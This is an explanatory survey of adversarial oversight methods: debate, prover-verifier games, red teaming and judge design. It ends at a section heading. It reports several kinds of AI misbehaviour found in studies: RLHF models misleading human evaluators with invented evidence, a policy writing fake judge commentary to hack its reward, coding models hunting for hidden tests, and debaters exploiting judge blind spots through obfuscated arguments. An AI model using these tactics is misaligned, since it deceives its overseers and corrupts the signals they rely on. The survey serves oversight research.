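# Adversarial Roles in AI Oversight and Training: Debate, Prover-Verifier Games, and Co-Evolving Generators and Solvers

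## The oversight problem and the adversarial roles that address it

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. One group of methods gives models opposing roles, such as arguing and rebutting, or writing proofs and trying to tell which are valid. The contest is meant to expose errors that a person or a weaker model would miss alone. Developers also use similar contests simply to make models better or safer, with one model setting problems for another to solve or attacking another's safety training.

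After a language model has learned to predict text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning. The model, called the "policy", produces an output, something assigns that output a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Adversarial roles address a weakness in where that reward comes from.

### Training on approval

For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so developers rely on human judgments instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and trained the agent on those comparisons. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the three steps of the version for language models, known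 as RLHF. Developers first train a model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences and fit a "reward model" that predicts them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. Lambert describes this reward as at best a proxy for the real objective, one that training can over-optimize.

The approach assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. It is often true. For example, a person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it did one. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and training then rewards answers that look right even if they are wrong.

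In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. A model either chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, or wrote a program. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points on programming, but correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. Its programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

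Three minutes is a short time for a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the models were small by current standards (7 billion parameters), so the exact figures probably do not generalize. The programming reward also simulated human habits, rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests, instead of using a model fitted to human ratings. Still, the training pipeline was standard, and nobody had set out to train a misleading model.

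### AI judges, answer keys and reward hacking

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and two substitutes have become common. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the output and supplies the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with a known one or running a program against tests. RLAIF's main appeal is that, unlike RLVR, it can be used on tasks that have no such check.

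*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how an AI judge can fail. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training of its own. It read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the average vote was the reward. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement in this run.

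Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73%, against 77% in a separate RLVR run that did use the key. It then fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer who had no key and watched only the reward would have seen steady progress. The policy had begun inserting commentary into its solutions, written as if by the judge or by a critic reviewing the work. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

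This is reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artifacts, without improving the outcome the developer intended. Because the reward here comes from a judge, "judge hacking" is the more precise term.

Automatic checks do not remove the problem. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models hard software problems in an environment sealed so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway. Some searched the project's history for the published fix, and some searched the file system for hidden tests. These attempts did not succeed, and they clustered on the hardest problems. Gui interprets them as a shortcut the models had learned in earlier training environments where answers did leak. *EvalSafetyGap* reports a suggestive comparison on one benchmark, where DeepSeek-V3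 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one model family under one protocol, and the survey warns against inferring a general rate from it.

So the supervisor needs help, and the search for it is called "scalable oversight". Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish two meanings of the term: a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and a mechanism that catches a model's false statements while it is in use. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. It is also not settled whether the proposals work where they would matter most. *Automated alignment is harder than you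 think* (2026) argues that better-trained human judges and better interfaces would help but would probably not be enough, and that it is unclear whether debate and related methods work on loosely defined research tasks.

Leike and colleagues proposed giving evaluators AI assistants, with each generation of trained agents helping people evaluate the next. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed an opponent that argues against the answer being evaluated. A model rewarded for defeating an answer gains from finding its flaws, whereas an assistant trained on approval may gain just as much from reassuring the evaluator. However, the opponent's reward still comes from a judge with the same blind spots as the evaluator.

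### Red teams, forgers and perturbed images

Assigning someone to act as an opponent is a much older practice than machine learning. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours of red and blue teams to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. The term "red team" seems to be American. In Cold War simulations by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union and the blue team the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates formal military use of the term to the 1960s or earlier. The National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s. In AI, a red team tries to make a model misbehave. Majumdar and colleagues criticize this as narrower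 than the original practice, which questioned a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out.

Machine learning turned the opponent into a term in an equation. The two main ancestors are now history, and they matter here for the form of their objectives. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a fake sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D looks at a sample and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Their objective is

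$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real sample and E denotes an average. The discriminator raises the expression by giving real samples high probabilities and fakes low ones, and the generator lowers it by producing fakes that the discriminator gives high probabilities. In the idealized case, where both networks can represent any function, the solution is for the generator to reproduce the distribution of the real data exactly and for the discriminator to output one half for every sample.

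Adversarial training applies the same idea to defence. Researchers had found that tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

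Here θ denotes the model's parameters, x an image and y its correct label, with each pair (x, y) drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. The attacker adds to the image a change δ from a set S of permitted changes, and the loss L grows as the model's prediction gets worse. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker finds the permitted change to each image that makes the loss largest, and in the outer part, training picks the parameters that give the lowest average loss under these attacks.

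If the loss is small for every change in S, no permitted attack works. This guarantee covers only changes in S, and it depends on the inner search having found the worst case, which Mądry and colleagues could only approximate by following gradients from many starting points. Against their strongest attacks, their best networks in 2017 kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. For a language model, S has no such simple definition, because an attack can be almost any text.

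### The vocabulary of games

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks, explains that this kind of training is easier to describe as a game than as ordinary optimization because each player's loss depends on the other player's parameters, which it cannot control. A few game theory terms therefore recur throughout this literature.

A game is *zero-sum* when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. In the debate version of the mathematics experiment, the solver receives the judge's average vote r and the critic receives 1 − r. This is strictly a constant-sum game, but the difference doesn't affect how either side should play. In *self-play*, a model plays against itself or a copy of itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned Go this way.

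A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. At a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both players choose each option at random a third of the time. Training may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists, because two learners can keep changing strategies in response to each other indefinitely.

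In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one side commits first and the other responds to what it sees. For example, a tax office publishes its audit rules, and taxpayers then fill in their returns. Adversarial training follows the same order, with the defender fixing θ before the attacker picks δ. The order matters for oversight because a checker that commits first must withstand opponents who have already studied it.

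A good verifier is complete and sound. These terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier, and *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) applied them to neural networks. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can convince it whenever the correct answer is yes, and *sound* if no prover can convince it when the correct answer is no. For example, a prover can show that a number is not prime by naming two smaller factors, which the verifier multiplies to check. This check is complete because every non-prime number has such factors, and sound because no prime does. A verifier needs both properties, since it could be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), which uses trained networks as both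 prover and verifier, aims only for approximate completeness and soundness.

*Best-of-N sampling* optimizes against a judge's scores without training anything. A model produces N outputs, the judge scores them all, and only the top-scoring one is kept. This improves the output if the judge is good, but if the judge is flawed, a larger N makes it more likely that the selected output is one the judge overrates. Experimenters can therefore use the method to preview what training against the same judge might do, using less compute.

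### The four families

The table gives the typical form of each game. Individual experiments depart from it, sometimes a long way.

| Family | Who plays | What each side is paid for | Who or what referees | Model kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A proposer and a critic, often one model in both roles | Proposer: the judge accepting its answer. Critic: the judge rejecting it | A human, or a weaker model that training leaves unchanged | The proposer, which can answer without a debate |
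| Prover-verifier | A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a smaller verifier | Helpful prover: convincing correct solutions. Sneaky prover: convincing incorrect ones. Verifier: telling them apart | Known correct answers, together with the verifier's own score | The helpful prover, the verifier, or both |
| Problem generator and solver | A model that writes tasks and a model that attempts them | Generator: valid tasks that the solver finds hard but not impossible. Solver: correct answers | An automatic check, or agreement among the solver's own answers | Usually the solver |
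| Attacker and defender | A model that writes harmful prompts and a model that answers them | Attacker: drawing out harmful output. Defender: safe responses, often with a bonus for staying helpful | A safety classifier or a judge model | Usually the defender |

The families differ largely in what acts as the referee. A prover-verifier game needs correct answers during training, so its designers must hope that a verifier trained on problems with known answers will stay reliable on problems without them. Debate doesn't need known answers, which makes it the most ambitious of the four and also the most vulnerable to a judge that is easily misled. Problem generation is not really a zero-sum game. A generator rewarded only for the solver's failures would do best by writing impossible tasks, so designers usually reward intermediate difficulty.

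### Why a weak model stands in for a person

Most experiments on debate and related methods study a judge who cannot check the work, but the experimenter has to know the right answer to score the judge. The usual solution is to choose a task with known answers and a judge that is worse at it than the model being supervised. A small language model can fill this role, and it can be run often enough to give the large number of verdicts that a training run needs, which people could not do.

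Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list several ways researchers create the gap between judge and debater. Some hide information from the judge, such as the passage that a question is about. Others use a larger model as the debater or let only the debater reason at length before answering. In Sudhir and colleagues' own experiment, only the debater had a calculator. The type of gap matters because a judge who hasn't seen the passage may still be able to follow an argument about it, while a less capable judge may not.

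The gap between judge and policy can also be small. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge alone could solve about 67% of the held-out problems, and the policy started slightly below that level and passed it during training. This is very different from a person overseeing a system that does work no person could do. Kenton and colleagues also note that their judge and policy have similar architectures and training data, so a human judge might fail in qualitatively different ways. In partial defence, they argue that if developers come to use each generation of models to judge the next, a weaker model judging a stronger one will be a real case of oversight and not just an analogy for it.

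## The debate game and its guarantee under perfect play

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and awards the win to the debater who gave the most true, useful information.

One of their examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. The first debater proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If neither has anything to add that would change the judge's mind, Bali wins. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because the debate follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. This path is supposed to be good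 evidence about the whole tree because each debater chose its strongest reply at every turn. Similarly, a novice at Go who can't evaluate a single move can still count the score when two experts finish a game.

The rules differ from those of a courtroom or a debating society. The debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater also wins by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if the others stand. Otherwise a debater could make twenty bad arguments and win because the opponent had time to answer only ten. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find this rule unnatural. A person moved by one emotional point may still believe it after a lesser point from the same debater turns out to be misleading.

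### Debate as a training method

Debate is proposed mainly as a way to train models, rather than as a way for users to get answers by reading two models' arguments. The judge's verdict is the reward during training, and the trained model can then answer without a debate. If bad answers reliably lose, the model should have stopped giving them by the end of training.

Kenton and colleagues also want debate to make an AI judge's rewards as accurate as possible, while people design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol instead of evaluating outputs one by one. A judge's mistakes in training are more serious than a user's, because a judge that keeps falling for a trick teaches the model to use it, while a user who falls for it gets one bad answer.

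Self-play also keeps the two sides evenly matched. Otherwise, a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Irving and colleagues were not sure that such training would converge. They describe a possible cycle in which both copies learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then become vulnerable to a copy that starts lying again.

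### What a limited judge can settle

The main theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in *polynomial time*, which means its running time can grow with, say, the square or cube of the question's length but cannot double with every added symbol. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

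Without any help, the judge can answer the questions in the class P, such as whether a list of names is in alphabetical order.

With one helper, it can also settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. A very large Sudoku grid may take impractically long to solve, but checking a completed one is quick. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes if

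$$\exists x\; H(q, x) = 1$$

which means that there is some x, here a completed grid, that the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues compare this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model may do things that the judge could not do, provided the judge can recognize a good result.

Now suppose the question is whether some program of at most 100 instructions gives the right output on every possible input. The proposer can show the judge a program, but the judge cannot try every input. An opponent can help by naming an input on which the program fails, and the judge then runs only that one. The question has become

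$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

where x is the program and y is the input that the critic picks. The answer is yes if the proposer has a program that survives every objection. This class is called Σ₂P, and theorists believe that it contains problems outside NP.

Further rounds let the debaters argue about a claim that is too large to check at once. Suppose a column of 1,024 numbers adds up to 5,000, but the proposer claims 5,005. The judge has no time to add the column, so the proposer must state the sum of each half, and gives 2,400 and 2,605. The judge checks that these add up to 5,005. The true sums are 2,400 and 2,600, so the critic challenges the second half, which narrows the dispute to 512 entries. The proposer splits those 512 in the same way. After ten rounds, one entry is left. The proposer has to claim it is an 8, the judge looks it up and sees a 3, and the critic wins.

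The judge has done ten additions and read one entry. If the proposer had told the truth from the start, every half-sum would have been true, and any challenge would have ended at an entry that matched the proposer's claim. A column of a million entries would take twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues give a similar protocol for counting the primes below a huge limit, where testing one number is easy but there are far too many to test them all.

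The same halving works for computations. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose the proposer claims to know the result of a computation with a billion steps. It states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. If the claimed result is wrong, the error lies in one half or the other, and the critic picks that half. After about thirty rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out. Because each round halves the computation, a polynomial number of rounds is enough even for one that is exponentially long. Written as a formula, the full debate is

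$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

and it is a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE can take this form. Irving and colleagues conclude that for any such problem there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. In principle, then, the judge's limits need not cap what the debaters can be trained to do.

The theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, but a human judge can't be tailored in this way. In the proof, the judge also never makes a mistake, and the debaters must know which half is wrong, which in the example means that both can add the whole column. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

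They also found that the halving trick can fail when a simulation involves chance, because a dishonest proposer can choose the random outcomes. It might claim that a fair coin landed heads thirty times in a row. Each toss is plausible by itself, so the critic has no single step to attack, although the odds against the whole sequence are about a billion to one. Fixing the random numbers in advance would solve this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic debaters could learn to play that version.

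### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw an image that the judge could not see. Each named a digit, and they then took turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke at a time, up to a total of four or six. The judge was a small neural network, trained beforehand to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen stroke pixels and left unchanged during the game. The player whose digit the judge rated as more likely won.

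The researchers told one player to be honest and the other to lie. The liar could pick any of the nine wrong digits, and the honest player got credit for an image only by beating all nine lies in separate games. The table shows the results, averaged over which player went first.

| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest player wins, liar names no digit in advance | 59.7% | 74.4% |
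| Honest player wins, liar must name a digit in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |

In the middle row, the liar won whenever the judge's top guess was wrong, so it could aim for an 8 and switch to a 3 if the pixels fit that better. Making it commit to one digit accounts for about half of the total improvement with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. Part of that gain comes from giving the judge an easier task. On random pixels, the judge has to pick the right digit out of ten, but in the committed game it only compares two, so the headline figures of 59.4% and 88.9% are not fully comparable.

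The experiment tests whether honesty is the better strategy when both players can select evidence but not fake it, and for this judge it usually was. It does not test whether a judge can detect a false statement, because a revealed pixel is always real. It also does not test training, because the players learned nothing. A search program with full access to the judge chose their moves by trying 10,000 continuations per turn. The experiment also involved no language and no humans.

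It was particularly easy for the liar to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 has strokes that a 5 lacks, but the rules gave the honest player no way to point out that those spaces were blank.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a later reworking of the experiment, makes the result look less impressive. The original compared debate only with random pixels. The reworking adds consultancy, in which a single player chooses both the answer and all the evidence. The judge saw four of an image's 36 cells. With a fixed judge, consultancy got worse as the consultant searched harder for persuasive cells, while debate held steady. At the strongest search, debate chose the right answer 4.8% to 22.9% more often than consultancy, depending on the images. But its advantage was at most 2.9% over a consultant that did not select its evidence and in effect averaged the judge's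 opinion over many random views. The opponent seems to have protected the judge from manipulation but given it little new information.

The comparison changed again when the researchers trained the judge on the evidence that players showed it. On MNIST, a judge that did not see the players' claims then reached 95.8% accuracy with a consultant and 92.3% in the best form of debate. Few real tasks allow this kind of training, because it requires knowing the right answers. But the result suggests that much of debate's advantage in the 2018 set-up arose because the judge treated carefully selected pixels as if they were random.

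### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base their whole proposal on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, they hope that two optimal players will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They think the claim is empirical and may hold in some settings but not in others.

It clearly holds for the column of numbers. The liar needs a false figure in every round, and the critic only has to point to it. Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game in which two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. Suppose the honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green above or below it. The researchers report that lying was extremely difficult for players who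 understood the game, though they ran no formal experiment.

Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) presents a model in which one can prove when the truth wins. The world is a list of features, and the question is about a quantity that depends on some of them. The debaters give their answers, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They never lie about a feature because the judge could check it. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on each revealed feature but ignores that a debater chose to reveal it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

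If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate ends with the correct answer, because either debater can reveal them all. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

For example, suppose a machine works only if all 20 of its parts are sound. The machine does work, but the judge thinks each part is as likely to be broken as sound. Each debater can reveal ten facts. The honest debater reveals ten sound parts, while the dishonest debater reveals ten facts about something else. The judge now puts the chance that the other ten parts are all sound at 1 in 1,024 and sides with the dishonest debater, who made no false statement about any part.

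On other questions, the judge keeps changing its mind. If the answer depends on whether the number of broken parts is odd or even, each newly revealed fault reverses it. A judge who assumes each time that no more faults will come will confidently agree with whoever spoke last. A debater can also stall until the judge runs out of patience, by raising a problem that looks fatal and takes several turns to explain away.

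Debate does much better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a particular car. Each argument then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, and these shifts add up, so both sides present their strongest arguments and the order doesn't matter. The judge goes wrong only if the evidence that nobody had time to present favours one side. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest testing a debate by swapping the order of speakers. If the result changes much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

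The machine example depends on Kovařík and Carey's rule that debaters can only reveal individual features. Irving and colleagues' game has no such rule, so the honest debater could claim that all 20 parts are sound, and the opponent would have to name a broken one or concede. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical to debate's success. In the MNIST experiments, too, the liar did far better when it could avoid naming a digit, so lying seems to be harder mainly when the rules force the liar to be specific.

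Even then, the critic has to find the flaw, which may be too hard if the lie is buried in a long enough argument, and the judge has to recognize it as a flaw. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles. Rewriting one side's speeches with devices such as jargon and fallacies moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. With an effect like this, training would reward rhetoric as well as truth, though it would not favour liars over honest debaters.

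### Judges with systematic errors

Systematic mistakes by the judge are a greater worry than random ones, because a debater can earn reward from the same mistake every time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that random mistakes should average out over training. Irving and colleagues were already concerned about one systematic mistake, belief bias, which is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion.

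Even a very rare error by the judge can decide a debate. Suppose the judge misreads only one of the 1,024 numbers, always seeing an 8 where there is a 3. The judge is right about 99.9% of the entries, but a proposer who knows about the error can claim a total of 5,005 and always put the extra 5 in the half that contains the misread entry. The other half-sum is true, so the critic can only challenge the false one. After ten rounds, the judge looks at the entry, sees an 8 and rules for the proposer. An honest proposer would lose in the same way to a critic that steered the debate to that entry. Halving lets a weak judge settle a huge question by checking a single entry, but a debater can choose which entry that is.

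*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) analyses judges of this kind in recursive debates, which repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones. According to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, and diverse juries may reduce the risk.

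Another approach is to require the proposer to win despite the judge's errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. It lets the critic choose a fraction ε of questions and overwrite the human's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors that size.

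The protocol trades some precision for robustness. For the column of numbers, an ε of 1% would let the critic overwrite ten entries. Changing just one is enough to refute any claim about the exact total. But if every entry is between 0 and 9, ten changes can lower the total by at most 90, so the claim that it exceeds 4,900 is safe.

The difficulty is deciding what ε is a fraction of. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might lead them to very unusual questions, most of which fall in the remaining 1%. A commenter on the post also objected that a critic that knows the topic in advance can use its whole allowance on the few answers that matter, which may make many true claims impossible to defend. Measuring ε is also hard where there are no known answers to compare with. One suggestion in the discussion is to raise ε until the protocol stops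 being useful and then lower it slightly, which would base ε on how much error developers can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong.

Juries have a similar weakness. If nine judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 2% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 20% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the cases in between. The variance of a panel's error is proportional to

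$$\frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,\big[1 + (K-1)\bar\rho\big]$$

where K is the number of judges, p is each judge's error rate and ρ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With no correlation, the variance falls steadily as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth only about two independent ones.

Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent votes, and the best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than its best single judge. In Carro and colleagues' test of juries, a weighted vote gave the best results for people, but enlarging panels of models from three to seven did not help. People with different backgrounds may share fewer blind spots. Still, a debater trained against a jury would be rewarded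 for finding the blind spots its members do share, so the jurors' errors could be more correlated in debates than on ordinary questions.

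## Arguments too costly to refute, and protocols designed against them

In the column-of-numbers example, the critic always knows which half-sum is false because it can add the numbers itself. A critic that couldn't do this could lose to a liar even in front of a perfect judge. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that people debating physics problems had run into this problem.

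To qualify as a judge, a person had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. One problem in early debates was that a dishonest debater would use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this through *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next. (With human debaters, a teammate who has read only the earlier part can stand in for the copy.) But Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

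### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a debater defends a wrong answer with a 100-step argument in which every step is necessary and exactly one is false. The honest opponent has solved the problem another way, so it can infer that the argument contains an error, but it can't locate the error because every step looks plausible. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step and sides with the dishonest debater.

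The liar doesn't need to know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong, so finding the error means settling A. The debater can then split both assertions the same way with new statements. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and only one is false. In the physics debates, the debaters did this informally by choosing subclaims that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about even odds if it was wrong.

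A dishonest opponent can claim that a correct argument must contain an error somewhere, so the judge can't safely reject every long argument that a knowledgeable opponent says is flawed. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, the judge checks a step that turns out to be fine and hears two debaters disagree about the chance of an error elsewhere. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments for comparison. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

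Sometimes the honest debater can explain why its opponent's argument is suspicious. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factors. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows that one range contains a factor but not which. A judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a search this hard. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no such warning sign. An expert who has solved many similar problems may feel that an approach is messy but be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson.

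They concluded that a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, and those robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. That is far less than the PSPACE result had seemed to cover. They showed that people can construct obfuscated arguments for the physics questions they studied, but not how often a trained model would do so, and nobody had systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Later protocols have still followed the same division. Some make the argument searchable, and others require it to be robust.

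### Writing out every step

The original theory of debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead requires that the honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with no limit. The judge must do much less work than either debater.

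Their theory treats human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers questions but reveals nothing about how it works. The judge consults the oracle by asking a person, while the debaters mostly predict what a person would say, which takes no human time.

In the simplest protocol, the proposer writes out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The critic names one step, and the judge checks only that step. Because every step is checkable, the critic can predict a person's verdict on each step of the 100-step argument and point to the false one.

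If the argument has T steps, the debaters need time roughly proportional to T log T, and the judge's work grows only with log T. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer would read only a small, fixed number of sentences for each contract used in training.

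People don't always agree, so in a second protocol the proposer states probabilities. Suppose the proposer is a model reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one for a methodological flaw. It must state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

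This protocol works well only if small changes in people's judgements don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. Formally, if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K², regardless of the argument's length. In the worst case, though, K is itself proportional to the length, which eliminates the savings. Even for K = 1, the published formula gives roughly 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The formula comes from a proof that wasn't optimised to keep this number low, but it shows that the number can be large even when it doesn't grow with the argument's length.

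The results cover any problem that a model could solve in a polynomial number of steps while consulting people. They also cover problems where the model must find a solution itself, if a person could verify it by reading a long enough justification.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They call the minimum number of bits the *debate query complexity* of the problem. Suppose the proposer claims to know the output of a circuit with a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. It writes down the output of every gate, and the critic writes down the address of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the address, which takes 20 bits, and then the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. That makes 23 bits out of more than a million. In general, a circuit of s gates requires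 at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. No protocol can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input, because the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits for an input of length n.

The judge's reading time is therefore unlikely to limit debate. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the faulty gate. It doesn't address obfuscated arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such a small number of bits is still enough when the debaters have realistic computing limits.

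Doubly-efficient debate works for debaters with limited compute, but it requires the proposer to write out the whole argument. If the proposer has written a large program, it must document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can be completely infeasible even when a version that an AI could check is quite short. Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters could skip most of the argument, but this also allows errors to go unnoticed.

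### Prover-estimator debate

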